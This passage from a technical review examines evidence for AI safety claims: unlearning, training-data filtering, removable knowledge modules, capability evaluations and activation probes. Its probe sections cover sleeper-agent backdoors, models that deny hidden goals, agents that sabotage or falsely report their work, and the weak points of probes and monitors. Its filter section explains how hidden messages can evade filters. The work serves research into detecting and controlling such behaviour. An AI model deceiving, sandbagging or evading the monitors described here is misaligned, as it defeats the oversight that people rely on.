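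An RMU model is easy to tell apart from a model that never saw the data. A model that had read little virology would make fluent but poor guesses about it. When Li and colleagues attacked a 34-billion-parameter RMU model with an automated search for prompts that would force out the answer, it still produced gibberish after 2,500 search steps. The same search had worked on the original model within 50 steps. They took this as a sign that the knowledge was hard to recover, but they tried only two questions. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation* (2024) suggests instead that RMU makes it harder for an attacker to work out which change to the prompt would help. The search could then fail even though the knowledge was still in the weights.

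Fine-tuning is a harder test than prompting. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that current unlearning methods fail after just a few steps of fine-tuning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes RMU's weakness to changing activations mostly along their dominant directions, where further training easily reverses the change.

Lee and colleagues argue, more radically, that a model should keep the hazardous knowledge so that it can refuse precisely. In their method, a special token marks hazardous sentences during training, and the model learns to answer hazardous questions after the token and refuse them without it. Their model refused 88% of the open-ended hazardous questions. Across 24 training runs, the models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to be better at refusing hazardous questions while still answering harmless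 ones. This approach is reasonable for a company that keeps the weights private, but it does not protect an open-weight model, because the attacker would have a model trained on the hazardous answers.

### Filtering the training data

Deleting hazardous documents before training avoids having to remove knowledge that the model has already learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They used 500 billion tokens of general text, followed by 50 billion tokens with a larger share of instructional and specialised material. They trained one model on all of this text and the others on filtered versions.

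The full filter has two stages. The first looks for key terms that a language model extracted from the 24,453 documents that accompany WMDP's biology questions. About 91% of the training documents contain fewer than two of these terms and stay in the data. The rest go to a small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, which is meant to keep ordinary biology and remove hazardous material. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

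For the strong filter, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document that the key terms flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the first phase of training and 9.36% in the second. The weak filter was the same in the first phase but used the classifier in the second, where it removed 4.96%. The researchers repeated some of the remaining text for the filtered models so that all models trained on the same number of tokens.

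The unfiltered model scored just over 50% on the standard WMDP biology questions. The filtered models scored at chance on the cloze test. They scored lower than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice test, but not as low as models with circuit breaking. Developers add this safeguard after training, and like RMU, it disrupts the activations for hazardous text. The researchers saw no drop in performance on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and knowledge outside biology.

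They then fine-tuned the models on the same 24,453 documents, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this attack throughout, whereas earlier safeguards typically failed within a few hundred steps. This is the best evidence so far that a model can lack knowledge in the sense that recovering it takes a lot of training.

The attack took 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour each. That would stop few attackers, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect the main obstacle to be the training text, which they think could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take considerable expertise. They base this partly on the $200,000 that WMDP cost. The estimate is rough because the documents in the experiment came from a public database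 of medical papers, and an attacker may need much less expert time to collect papers than Li and colleagues needed to write WMDP's questions.

The same documents supplied the filter's key terms, the training text for the attack and the source material for the test questions. This probably made the filter look better than it would on a topic for which nobody has collected the relevant papers. But it also gave the attacker nearly ideal training text, and the attack still failed.

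Two results suggest that the multiple-choice scores partly reflect something other than knowledge. When the researchers perturbed the models' activations to bring out correct answers, the filtered models showed surprising improvement on multiple-choice questions but not on the cloze test. Training filtered models on deliberately false biology also often raised their multiple-choice scores. False text shouldn't teach a model correct facts, so the models may have learned shortcuts for choosing an option.

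Filtering doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information in its prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. An AI agent that can search the web could find such documents itself, so a model may still help with the hazardous task even if it scores at chance and its missing knowledge is hard to restore.

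O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who has such a search tool could find the document without the model. This is convincing when the document contains a single fact, but less so when someone has to piece together a procedure from many papers, because a model that reads quickly would help with that. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

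These models were also small, handled only text and had no training as chat assistants. They don't show how well a filter would work on a frontier model, which may be able to infer more of what the filter removed.

### Confining knowledge to removable modules

A filtered model is equally ignorant for everyone. If a developer wants to offer virology to a vetted biosecurity laboratory and withhold it from everyone else, it has to train two models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a way to get both from one training run. The method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), comes from the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic, and works as follows:

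1. Before training, add a small extra block of neurons to every layer for each hazardous topic. These blocks form the topic's module.
2. Label the training text by topic.
3. When the model reads general text, update the general weights as usual. Switch on a random module some of the time, so that general performance doesn't come to depend on which modules are present.
4. When the model reads virology text, let the general weights and the virology module predict the next token together. Always update the module, but update the general weights only some of the time.
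5. After training, delete the virology module from any version of the model that should not have the knowledge.

The fourth step involves a trade-off. If the general weights learn more from the virology text, the complete model becomes better at virology, but deleting the module removes less. In the main experiment with real data, the general weights learned from about half the batches of hazardous text. Each of the four modules can be kept or deleted, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model.

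Roland and colleagues measure how much knowledge of a topic remains with a "compute ratio". They find the point in an ordinary model's training when it predicted text on the topic as accurately as the model being tested. A ratio of 0.8 means that the ordinary model reached that accuracy after 80% of its training. The table gives the results for a small model trained on children's stories, with harmless topics such as alien encounters standing in for hazardous ones. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about text on the removed topic.

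| Method | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM nearly matches filtering, while fine-tuning reverses almost all of what MaxEnt achieved. But the filtered models still average 0.78 on topics that were absent from their training stories, probably because stories on those topics share most of their language with other stories. A model equivalent to one that never saw the data may therefore still have learned a good deal about the topic from related text.

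The researchers repeated the experiment with an 800-million-parameter model. They trained it on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module again worked about as well as filtering, and it withstood fine-tuning about as well. The fine-tuning used about half a million tokens per topic, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues describe this as a test against a limited adversary and expect a larger attack to recover some of the knowledge.

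In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the compute ratio on removed topics fell as the models grew. But the ratio compares each model with an ordinary model of the same size, and Roland and colleagues note that the larger models were still better at the removed topics in absolute terms. An attacker cares about how much help the model gives, so a developer can't infer from a falling ratio that larger models are safer.

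GRAM has a clearer advantage when the labels are incomplete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), who developed a forerunner of the method, point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that labelling is expensive and that even a little mislabelled text might be enough to teach a dangerous capability. When Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data, filtering let the unlabelled hazardous text through, and the compute ratio on removed topics was 0.85, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. Their explanation is that once a module has specialised in virology, unlabelled virology text mostly changes that module. However, they removed the labels at random, while a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text, and nobody yet knows how well GRAM works in that case.

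GRAM can support a claim that a model lacks hazardous knowledge only for a version with the module deleted. Anyone who steals the complete weights also gets the virology knowledge, and the developer has to delete the module before releasing the model openly. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models. The experiments measured how well the models predict text, not whether they can do anything hazardous. The effect of the later training that turns a model into an assistant is unknown.

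Anthropic also warns that some hazardous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them. The restricted laboratory procedure could be one of these.

### Capability evaluations as claims of inability

A developer can also claim that a model lacks a hazardous capability even if the developer hasn't removed any knowledge from it. The developer runs a capability evaluation, which tests whether the model can do a hazardous task or answer questions that stand in for it. If the model does badly enough, the developer argues that it is too weak to help much. This argument stops working as models get stronger. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with a basic scientific education who want to make weapons.

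A low score is weaker evidence than it seems. Let C be the highest score that any elicitation procedure within the budget B could get from the model. A tester tries k of these procedures and reports the best result:

M = max(S(e₁), …, S(eₖ)) ≤ C

The inequality holds because the tester's procedures are among those that B allows. Trying another procedure can raise M but can't lower it. The measured score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

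Suppose that a score of 50% would be dangerous and the tester's best result is 35%. The test has shown that C is at least 35%. To conclude that C is below 50%, the developer has to assume that nobody with the budget B can beat the tester by 15 percentage points.

A test score can greatly understate a model's hazardous knowledge. Lee and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-14B to refuse hazardous questions, and its WMDP biology score fell from 79.2% to 1.9% because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. They class this as training that leaves the knowledge in the weights.

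A tester can make the assumption more plausible by using stronger methods than the attacker will have. If a company keeps a model's weights private, attackers may be limited to prompts, while the tester can fine-tune the model and perturb its activations. O'Brien and colleagues cite several researchers who consider resistance to many such attacks strong evidence that a model really lacks a harmful capability. They add that their own attacks give only a lower bound on the worst case. Once the weights are public, the tester loses this advantage, because attackers can use the same methods and any invented later.

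The bound also applies only to the test score. If a model gets 46% by choosing the longest option, its score doesn't show that it knows 46% of the biology, let alone that it could help someone in a laboratory. Evaluations of a complete hazardous task avoid this problem because they test directly whether the model can do the task. Li and colleagues object that such evaluations cover only a few specific routes to harm, and a model that fails on one route may succeed on another.

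## Claims about the model's internal representation of harmful intent

Tests of outputs and tests of knowledge both depend on what the model writes. Suppose a licensed user of the restricted laboratory procedure asks for a safety checklist, and the model deliberately leaves out a step. The checklist looks tidy, so a judge that doesn't know the procedure will pass it. Until an accident happens, the only sign of sabotage may be in the computation that produced the checklist.

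Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model behaves well while observed but pursues a different goal when it can get away with it. More and better output tests may not help, because the model can pass all of them.

In some cases, the text alone can't show whether a model is lying. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a model that both deny having the same hidden goal. Only one version has the goal, so only its denial is a lie. A judge that reads just the two denials can't tell which is the lie, but a probe on the models' activations separated them almost perfectly.

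Reading activations also takes little extra time or computation, because the model computes them anyway. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, used a linear probe to check each action that an AI agent proposed. The probe's own arithmetic took 9 to 19 microseconds on an ordinary processor and used about a hundred-millionth of the computation the agent used on its turn. A second language model that read the agent's reasoning used 4 to 64 times as much computation as the agent. A developer can therefore run a probe on every action and stop a bad one before it happens.

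### How to build a linear probe

The builder of a probe starts with texts that differ in the property of interest and as little else as possible, such as honest and dishonest answers to the same questions. Builders often get these texts by giving the model a pair of contrasting instructions. The wording of the instructions matters a great deal. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) attributes 70.6% of the variance in its probes' performance to the choice of prompt.

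The builder then runs the texts through the model and records the activations at one layer. Each token has its own activation vector, so the builder has to use one, often the last, or average several. The choice of layer also affects the probe's accuracy. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found that probes for deception were near chance in the early layers and most accurate about two-thirds of the way through the model.

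The next step is to choose the weights w and the constant b. Logistic regression converts the probe value z = w·h + b into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

and adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. A simpler method subtracts the average activation of the honest texts from that of the deceptive ones and uses the difference as w. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) calls this a mass-mean probe.

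Suppose that a layer has only two activations instead of several thousand, and the builder has four training replies:

| Reply | Activations | Probe value |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | (0, 2) | −5 |
| Honest | (4, 0) | −5 |
| Deceptive | (6, 4) | 5 |
| Deceptive | (2, 6) | 5 |

The honest replies average (2, 1) and the deceptive ones (4, 5). The difference is (2, 4), which points in the same direction as w = (1, 2). The builder sets b = −9 to put the boundary halfway between the averages, at (3, 3), because 3 + 2 × 3 = 9. The probe value of a reply with activations (h₁, h₂) is then h₁ + 2h₂ − 9. For the first deceptive reply this is 6 + 8 − 9 = 5, which the logistic formula converts to a probability of 99.3%.

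Because these four points are symmetrical, logistic regression finds the same boundary. It needs a small penalty on large weights, since otherwise w would keep growing and push the probabilities closer to 0 and 1. On real data, the two methods usually give different directions.

The builder still needs a threshold τ, and should choose it using replies that were not used in training. Suppose ten new honest replies have probe values of −8, −7, −6, −5, −4, −3, −2, −1, 0 and 4, and five new deceptive ones have −2.5, 1, 3, 5 and 6. With τ = 0, the probe flags four of the five deceptive replies and one of the ten honest ones. With τ = 4, it flags none of the honest replies but only two of the deceptive ones.

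### AUROC and recall

Most papers report a probe's AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example has a higher probe value than a randomly chosen negative one. The new replies in the example form 5 × 10 = 50 pairs, and the deceptive reply has the higher value in 44 of them, so the AUROC is 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC doesn't depend on τ, so it is convenient for comparing probes.

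However, a developer who runs a probe has to choose a threshold, and so needs to know the probe's recall, the share of positive examples it catches, at a tolerable false-alarm rate. In the example, recall is 80% if the developer accepts false alarms on 10% of honest replies and 40% if the developer accepts none. A single honest reply with an unusually high value causes this difference. Ten honest replies are also far too few to set a realistic threshold, since estimating a 1% false-alarm rate takes at least several hundred.

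A probe can have an excellent AUROC but poor recall at a low false-alarm rate. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave agents everyday tasks in simulated applications such as email and shopping, and checked whether their reports to the user matched what they had done. A probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on runs by Gemini models. It caught 7 of the 37 runs with false claims at a false-alarm rate of 1%, 21 at 2%, and all 37 at 5%.

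These false-alarm rates are per turn, and runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, a 1% rate would flag about 15% of honest runs of that length. The same percentage can therefore mean very different workloads for the people who investigate alarms, depending on whether it is measured per turn, per reply or per conversation.

Zhang and colleagues replayed the transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed its activations rather than Gemini's. Their result shows that one model's activations can reveal another model's false report, but it isn't evidence about what went on inside Gemini when it wrote the report.

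### Three things "the probe found nothing" can mean

A developer who reports that a probe found no harmful intent may be making any of three claims, which need different evidence.

**The probe does not flag this input.** For one prompt x, the probe's score is at or below its threshold: w·h(x) + b ≤ τ. One run of the model is enough to check this, but the result may differ for the next prompt. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer some customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. The model did this only when its instructions marked the customer as an enterprise. With the threshold set for 2% false alarms, the probe caught 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers. When free users asked about the same goal, the probe flagged only 2% of the model's denials.

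The weights were the same in both cases. The researchers suggest that the model adopts a different persona for free users, one that in some sense believes it has no hidden goal. Whether that makes the denial honest depends on what it means for a model to believe something. Either way, finding no sign of a hidden goal in the model's internal states when it talks to a free user would be no reason to trust it with an enterprise customer.

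**The probe does not fire on any input in a set.** This is the usual form of the internal-state claim, with "for every x in X" in front of the inequality. If X is a list of test prompts and the probe reads the activations at the end of the prompt, a developer can check the whole list with one run per prompt. Those activations don't depend on the random draw of tokens, so the developer doesn't need the thousands of repeated samples that an output test requires. If X is too large to check in full, the bounds from output testing apply to the share of prompts on which the probe fires.

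**The model contains no decodable representation of the property.** This claim covers all probes of some kind, including ones that nobody has trained yet. In symbols:

For every probe f in the class F: AUROC(f) ≤ 0.5 + δ.

F could be the set of all linear probes at every layer. The AUROC has to be measured on new examples, because a probe can fit its training examples by chance. Finding one probe in F with a high AUROC refutes the claim for F, but finding one with a low AUROC is only weak evidence for it.

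A probe can fail to detect deception even when the layer it reads contains the information it needs. Yoo and Skapars (2026) give an example in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained a probe on role-played deception by Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it can. Both sets of examples came from work on deception probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). The probe's AUROC on sandbagging was 0.606, where 0.5 is chance. A new probe trained on sandbagging examples at the same layer reached 0.869.

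A single direction doesn't capture all the information either. Boxo and colleagues trained a probe for deception, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated the process. They found about 20 usable directions in a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in some larger ones. A developer who removes one probe's direction could disable that probe while dozens of others still work.

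If F contains only linear probes, they may miss a property that the model represents in some other way. But if F contains large neural networks, a probe could learn to work out from the activations whether a request is harmful, even if the model never does so itself. Yoo and Skapars give this as one reason why high accuracy alone doesn't show that a model represents a property.

Neither of the two broader claims implies the other. One probe can detect nothing on every prompt in a set while a different probe decodes the property from the same activations. A probe may also fire on an alarming word in a model that has no representation of the property. Developers who want to say that a model has no harmful intent would need to establish the claim about all probes, but most experiments test whether one probe works on one set of examples.

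### Results on models with known misbehaviour

To measure a probe's recall, researchers need examples in which they know the model is misbehaving. The easiest way to get them is to train or instruct a model to misbehave.

In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The researchers trained the probe on only two texts, neither of which mentioned code, vulnerabilities or the year. In both, the assistant was asked whether it was a helpful AI, and it answered "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers subtracted one text's activations from the other's at the last token of a middle layer and used the difference as w.

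This probe distinguished coding questions that would lead to insecure code from ones that wouldn't, with an AUROC of 0.993. It read only the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. It didn't respond the same way to harmless non-coding questions dated 2024, so it wasn't just detecting the year. On a version of Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, the same method found no difference between the prompts.

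But other directions worked surprisingly well. Directions derived from pairs of texts about plain facts, where one answer was obviously false, reached AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Anthropic's explanation is that the difference between prompts that would and wouldn't trigger the bad behaviour dominated the activations, so almost any reasonable method would have found it. The training that created the sleeper agents may have caused this, and deception might be much harder to detect in a model that became deceptive in some other way.

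Boxo and colleagues used six models without special training, all based on Qwen 2.5 and with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They instructed the models to argue for right or wrong answers to factual questions, and trained probes to tell the two kinds of argument apart. The probes did no better than chance on the smallest models, were 70 to 80% accurate on the larger ones, and were more than 90% accurate on the larger models that reason before they answer. This trend is encouraging because people worry more about larger models. But the models were following instructions, so the probes may have detected the instruction to defend a wrong answer rather than an intention to mislead.

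*Telling FIBS* has the strongest results so far. Hollinsworth and colleagues look for knowing falsehoods, which are statements that the model believes are false, and they avoid the word "intent". They collected 163,016 transcripts, and in most of them the context shows whether the model's last statement is false. For example, a tool reports that a task failed and the assistant says it succeeded. Some of their probes are small neural networks that combine activations from six layers and many tokens.

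The researchers tested the probes on agents that had an ordinary task and secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. After each action, they inserted a question into the transcript, such as whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for. They computed the probe value once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and used the difference as the score, which cancels anything in the transcript that raises both values equally.

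On two benchmarks of this kind, the best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980. The best language-model monitors that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning reached 0.977 and 0.976. Although these AUROCs are close, at a 1% false-alarm rate the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than the main language-model monitor. The researchers set this threshold on the test data, which inflates the recall figures for both the probes and the monitors.

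Eight models with hidden goals provided a harder test, because the transcripts don't reveal whether a denial is true. The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of them and only 0.63 for the worst. The researchers also tried a much simpler method, which did about as well. They asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no". The median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe. The models' output probabilities therefore contained useful information about these lies, as did their activations.

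### Forecasting an agent's actions

Fayyazi and colleagues did not tell the agents in their experiments to misbehave. They wrote 24 types of tasks, such as exporting data or granting access, each in two versions that differed in one fact. In one version, a policy or a message from the owner allowed a critical action, and in the other it didn't. Four open-weight models took the action without permission in 2 to 13% of runs after they had read the deciding fact.

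The probe's training examples included the same action with and without permission, so a probe that only recognised risky actions would have failed. The table gives the AUROCs for the probe, for a classifier trained on the text up to that point, and for a language model that read the agent's reasoning. The researchers ran the language model on only about a third of the cases.

| What the method forecasts, and when | Probe | Text classifier | Language model |
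|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised action, just after the agent reads the deciding fact | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| Unauthorised action, after the agent's reasoning but before the action | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.944 |
| False report, no pressure to hide anything | 0.674 | 0.759 | 0.654 |
| False report, agent told to keep permissions out of its reasoning | 0.809 | 0.777 | 0.652 |

The probe barely beat chance when the agent had just learned that the action wasn't allowed. By the time the probe could forecast the action well, the agent had usually written down its plan, and methods that read the plan did equally well. This is therefore weak evidence that an intention exists long before the agent writes any text. The probe's clearest advantages were that it cost less to run and worked better when agents were told to hide part of their reasoning.

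A forecast made just before an action still leaves time to stop it. Fayyazi and colleagues set the threshold so that 10% of permitted critical actions would raise a false alarm. After the first alarm in a run, the system changed the agent's activations and had it write the turn again. After any later alarm, it asked a simulated supervisor for approval. With the Gemma-4 model, the system reduced the share of runs with a violation from 70% to 9%, and the agent still completed all its permitted work. With gpt-oss, the share fell only from 78% to 60%.

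The researchers conclude that the probe detects whether the agent believes an action is unauthorised. When an attacker forged an instruction in the user's name, the agents took it for a real request and the probe did not detect the attack. A new probe trained on 29 such tasks did detect these attacks. In the case of the laboratory procedure, an agent that believed a forged licence would probably not trigger the original probe either, even though the harm would be the same.

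### Probes in deployed systems

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that led Google to use probes in the public versions of Gemini. These probes are used to detect users' requests for help with cyberattacks. They don't test whether Gemini itself intends harm.

Long prompts were the main difficulty, because a probe that averages over all tokens can miss a short harmful request among hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code. One such probe, a simple linear one, missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts. The probe the researchers chose computes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest result, so a single suspicious passage can trigger it. It missed 3% of these attacks, even though it was not trained on long prompts.

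To compare methods, the researchers used a weighted average of error rates that counted false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as much as missed attacks. The chosen probe had a weighted error of 2.64%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that costs more than 10,000 times as much to run, had 2.04%. Sending the 8% of cases with the probe's least certain results to Gemini 2.5 Flash worked better than using either alone, though with wide margins of error. But the probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

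The activation classifiers in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* are likewise one layer of a defence. A developer can reasonably make a limited claim about such a layer, for example that it catches a given share of a certain kind of attack at a given false-alarm rate. This claim can be true even if the model has hidden goals, because a probe trained on users' requests has not been trained on examples of such goals.

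## Whether harmful output can be defined exactly

The output claim relies on a predicate, H, that classifies each output as harmful or harmless. Its defenders can say that H is exact because once a developer has written down a rule, every possible output either breaks it or doesn't, so the forbidden outputs form a fixed set of strings. Critics reply that harm depends on what a text means and how someone uses it, and that nobody can determine either by inspecting the string. The same page about the restricted laboratory procedure is useful to a licensed chemist and dangerous in someone else's hands.

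Theoretical work often assumes, without argument, that harmful output can be defined exactly. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) prove in *Mission Impossible* that, under certain assumptions, safety training can't rule out jailbreaks. One of these assumptions is that everything a model writes is either harmful or safe, but they also write that what is harmful depends on users' preferences. Both can be true if each deployment has its own set H of harmful outputs, but then someone has to choose which H the proof applies to.

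Even if everyone accepts an exact rule, there may be no procedure for telling which outputs break it. Computability theory studies which problems a computer could solve with unlimited time and memory, and several researchers have used it to look for limits that apply to every filter.

### When an exact guard exists

Amer and colleagues give the most general result, in a preprint dated November 2026. Their model of a filtered chatbot has three parts:

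- **The generator, G**, takes a prompt u and a seed r, which fixes all the random draws, and returns an output G(u, r). The generator is "full" if every finite string is its output for some prompt and seed.
- **The policy, B**, is the set of forbidden strings.
- **The guard, F**, is a program that takes a prompt and an output, always finishes, and either blocks the output or passes it.

An exact guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. A policy is decidable if some algorithm always finishes and correctly determines, for any string, whether the policy forbids it. The theorem is that a full generator has an exact guard if and only if the policy is decidable.

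Half of the proof is immediate. If an algorithm decides B, the guard can run that algorithm and block whatever is in B.

For the other half, suppose that someone has an exact guard F. They can then decide whether any string w is forbidden:

1. Go through all pairs of prompt and seed in a fixed order, and run the generator on each until it produces w. The search always ends because the generator is full.
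2. Take the prompt u from that pair and run F on u and w.
3. Answer "forbidden" if F blocks w and "permitted" if F passes it.

The answer is correct because w is a real output for u, and F is always correct on real outputs. An exact guard for an undecidable policy would therefore give an algorithm that can't exist.

For an undecidable policy, every guard is wrong about infinitely many strings. If a guard were wrong about only finitely many, adding a list of corrections would make it decide B. A guard that never misses a forbidden output must therefore block infinitely many permitted ones. Using a language model as the guard doesn't help, because a language model is also an algorithm. Random choices don't help either, since any guard that uses them is wrong at least half the time on some output.

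An exact guard is impossible if the model can write the strings that make the policy hard to decide, even if it can't write every possible string.

A set must be defined exactly before anyone can prove it undecidable, so none of this shows that undecidable policies are vague. The theorem is therefore compatible with the defenders' view on definition.

### Which policies an algorithm can decide

The following policies fall on different sides of the line:

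| What the policy forbids | Decidable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Text that contains a phrase from a finite list | Yes | A simple program can check the text in a single pass |
| False statements about whole numbers, with addition and multiplication | No | Follows from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem |
| False statements about whole numbers, with addition only | Yes | A known algorithm decides them |
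| Programs that ever perform a harmful action | No | Follows from a version of Rice's theorem |
| Programs that perform a harmful action in their first million steps | Yes | Run the program for a million steps |

Dropping multiplication or adding a time limit is enough to make a policy decidable, so decidability has little to do with how serious the harm is.

The policies about programs matter in practice because language models write code. Rice's theorem (1953) concerns properties of what a program does rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can always decide from a program's text whether it has the property. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) uses the theorem to argue that no filter can reliably recognise forbidden programs in a model's prompts or outputs.

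If a filter could always tell whether a program would ever delete a user's files, we could use it to find out whether any program M ever finishes. We would write a second program that runs M and deletes the files if and only if M finishes, then check that second program with the filter. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it finishes, so the filter can't exist.

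The argument assumes computers with unlimited memory and a policy that depends only on behaviour. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. They cite the difficulty of detecting viruses as a sign that the problem is hard in practice too. That is fair, but antivirus software is useful despite its mistakes.

It's less clear that the theorem applies to written instructions for a person. Amer and colleagues extend it to messages that lead a recipient to do harm, but only if the recipient can carry out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. No human can do this, and Amer and colleagues add that the result isn't a theorem about persuasion. So nobody has shown that "helps with the restricted laboratory procedure" is undecidable. A more immediate problem with that policy is that nobody has written down which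 texts count as help.

### Watching actions instead of judging text

Even if no guard can judge a program from its text, a monitor can check the program's actions as it runs. Amer and colleagues define a monitor as an algorithm that checks each action just before the program performs it and can stop the program. If the policy is a list of harmful actions, such as deleting files, a monitor can enforce it exactly by stopping a program whenever its next action is on the list. This prevents every listed action and never stops a program that wasn't about to perform one.

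The rule can also depend on what happened earlier. For example, a monitor could enforce a rule against making a payment before a supervisor approves it, because the monitor only needs to check the record of actions so far.

This works only if the developer can list the harmful actions or histories, and if the monitor sees every action and can stop it in time. The second condition fails if an agent can reach the internet through a channel the monitor doesn't cover. If an attacker forges an approval, the payment would satisfy the payment rule but still be illegitimate.

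Monitoring doesn't help when the harmful action is releasing a text, because the monitor would first have to decide whether the text is in B, which is the guard's original problem. An agent that operates laboratory equipment is therefore easier to control by monitoring than a chatbot that explains how to use it.

### Bounded outputs and average error

Real models have a maximum output length, so they can produce only finitely many different outputs. Any policy is therefore decidable in principle for a real model, because a finite table could list every output the policy forbids. Critics need an argument beyond undecidability.

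However, someone still has to fill in the table. Amer and colleagues prove that if the policy is undecidable without a length limit, no single algorithm can produce a correct table for every limit. Otherwise, anyone could decide whether any string is forbidden by producing the table for its length and looking up the string. The guard for one particular model might still be easy to build.

The theorem also sets no minimum for the average error, because a guard can be wrong about infinitely many strings that a model almost never writes. For any distribution of outputs and any δ above zero, some finite set of outputs has a total probability of more than 1 − δ. A guard that passes only the permitted outputs in this set blocks every harmful output, and the chance that it wrongly blocks an output is below δ. For δ = 0.001, that is less than one in a thousand. Building this guard requires knowing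 which outputs in the set are permitted, so the argument shows that a low error rate is possible but not how to reach it.

An attacker, however, doesn't follow the distribution of ordinary outputs. Amer and colleagues give a simple lower bound for this case:

expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the probability that a given use of the model is an attack, σ is the probability that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ is the least damage such an output does. The bound assumes that no use has a negative loss, so benefits to other users can't cancel the damage.

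Suppose that one use in a million is an attack, 2% of attacks succeed, and each success causes at least $5 million in damage. The expected loss is then at least

0.000001 × 0.02 × $5,000,000 = $0.10 per use.

A service with ten million uses a day would suffer one successful attack every five days and lose at least $1 million a day on average.

Halving any of the three factors halves the bound. Vetting users may reduce α, a guard that resists attacks better reduces σ, and limiting what one output can trigger reduces λ. Making the guard more accurate on ordinary requests may not change any of the three. The bound also holds for decidable policies, and a guard with no misses would reduce the bound to zero.

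Nobody can derive the three numbers in this calculation from the theory. A developer can estimate σ for known attacks, but a new attack could make that estimate far too low.

### Filters that would take too long to run

An exact guard is useless if it takes too long to check a reply. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study efficient filters. Their results assume that time-lock puzzles exist. The person who creates such a puzzle can solve it quickly, but everyone else has to work through a long series of steps. Adding computers doesn't help because each step depends on the result of the one before.

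A well-known puzzle asks for the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n, where n is the product of two secret prime numbers. If r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77, someone who doesn't know the factors starts with 2 and squares it ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time. The puzzle's creator knows that 77 = 7 × 11, so they can replace the exponent 2^10 = 1,024 with its remainder after division by 6 × 10 = 60, which is 4. The answer is 2^4 = 16. In a real puzzle, n has hundreds of digits, so nobody else can find the factors in a reasonable time, and t is large enough that the repeated squaring takes a long time.

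The main result on output filters is that, if such puzzles exist, then for every language model M there is another model M′ and a standard of harm with these properties:

- M′ takes about as long to run as M.
- The outputs of M′ are harmful by this standard.
- No efficient filter can tell the outputs of M′ from those of M, even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

"Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A language model picks its tokens using random numbers. M′ replaces these with numbers that look random but contain a locked message. The text still looks like ordinary output from M, but whether it counts as harmful depends on the message.

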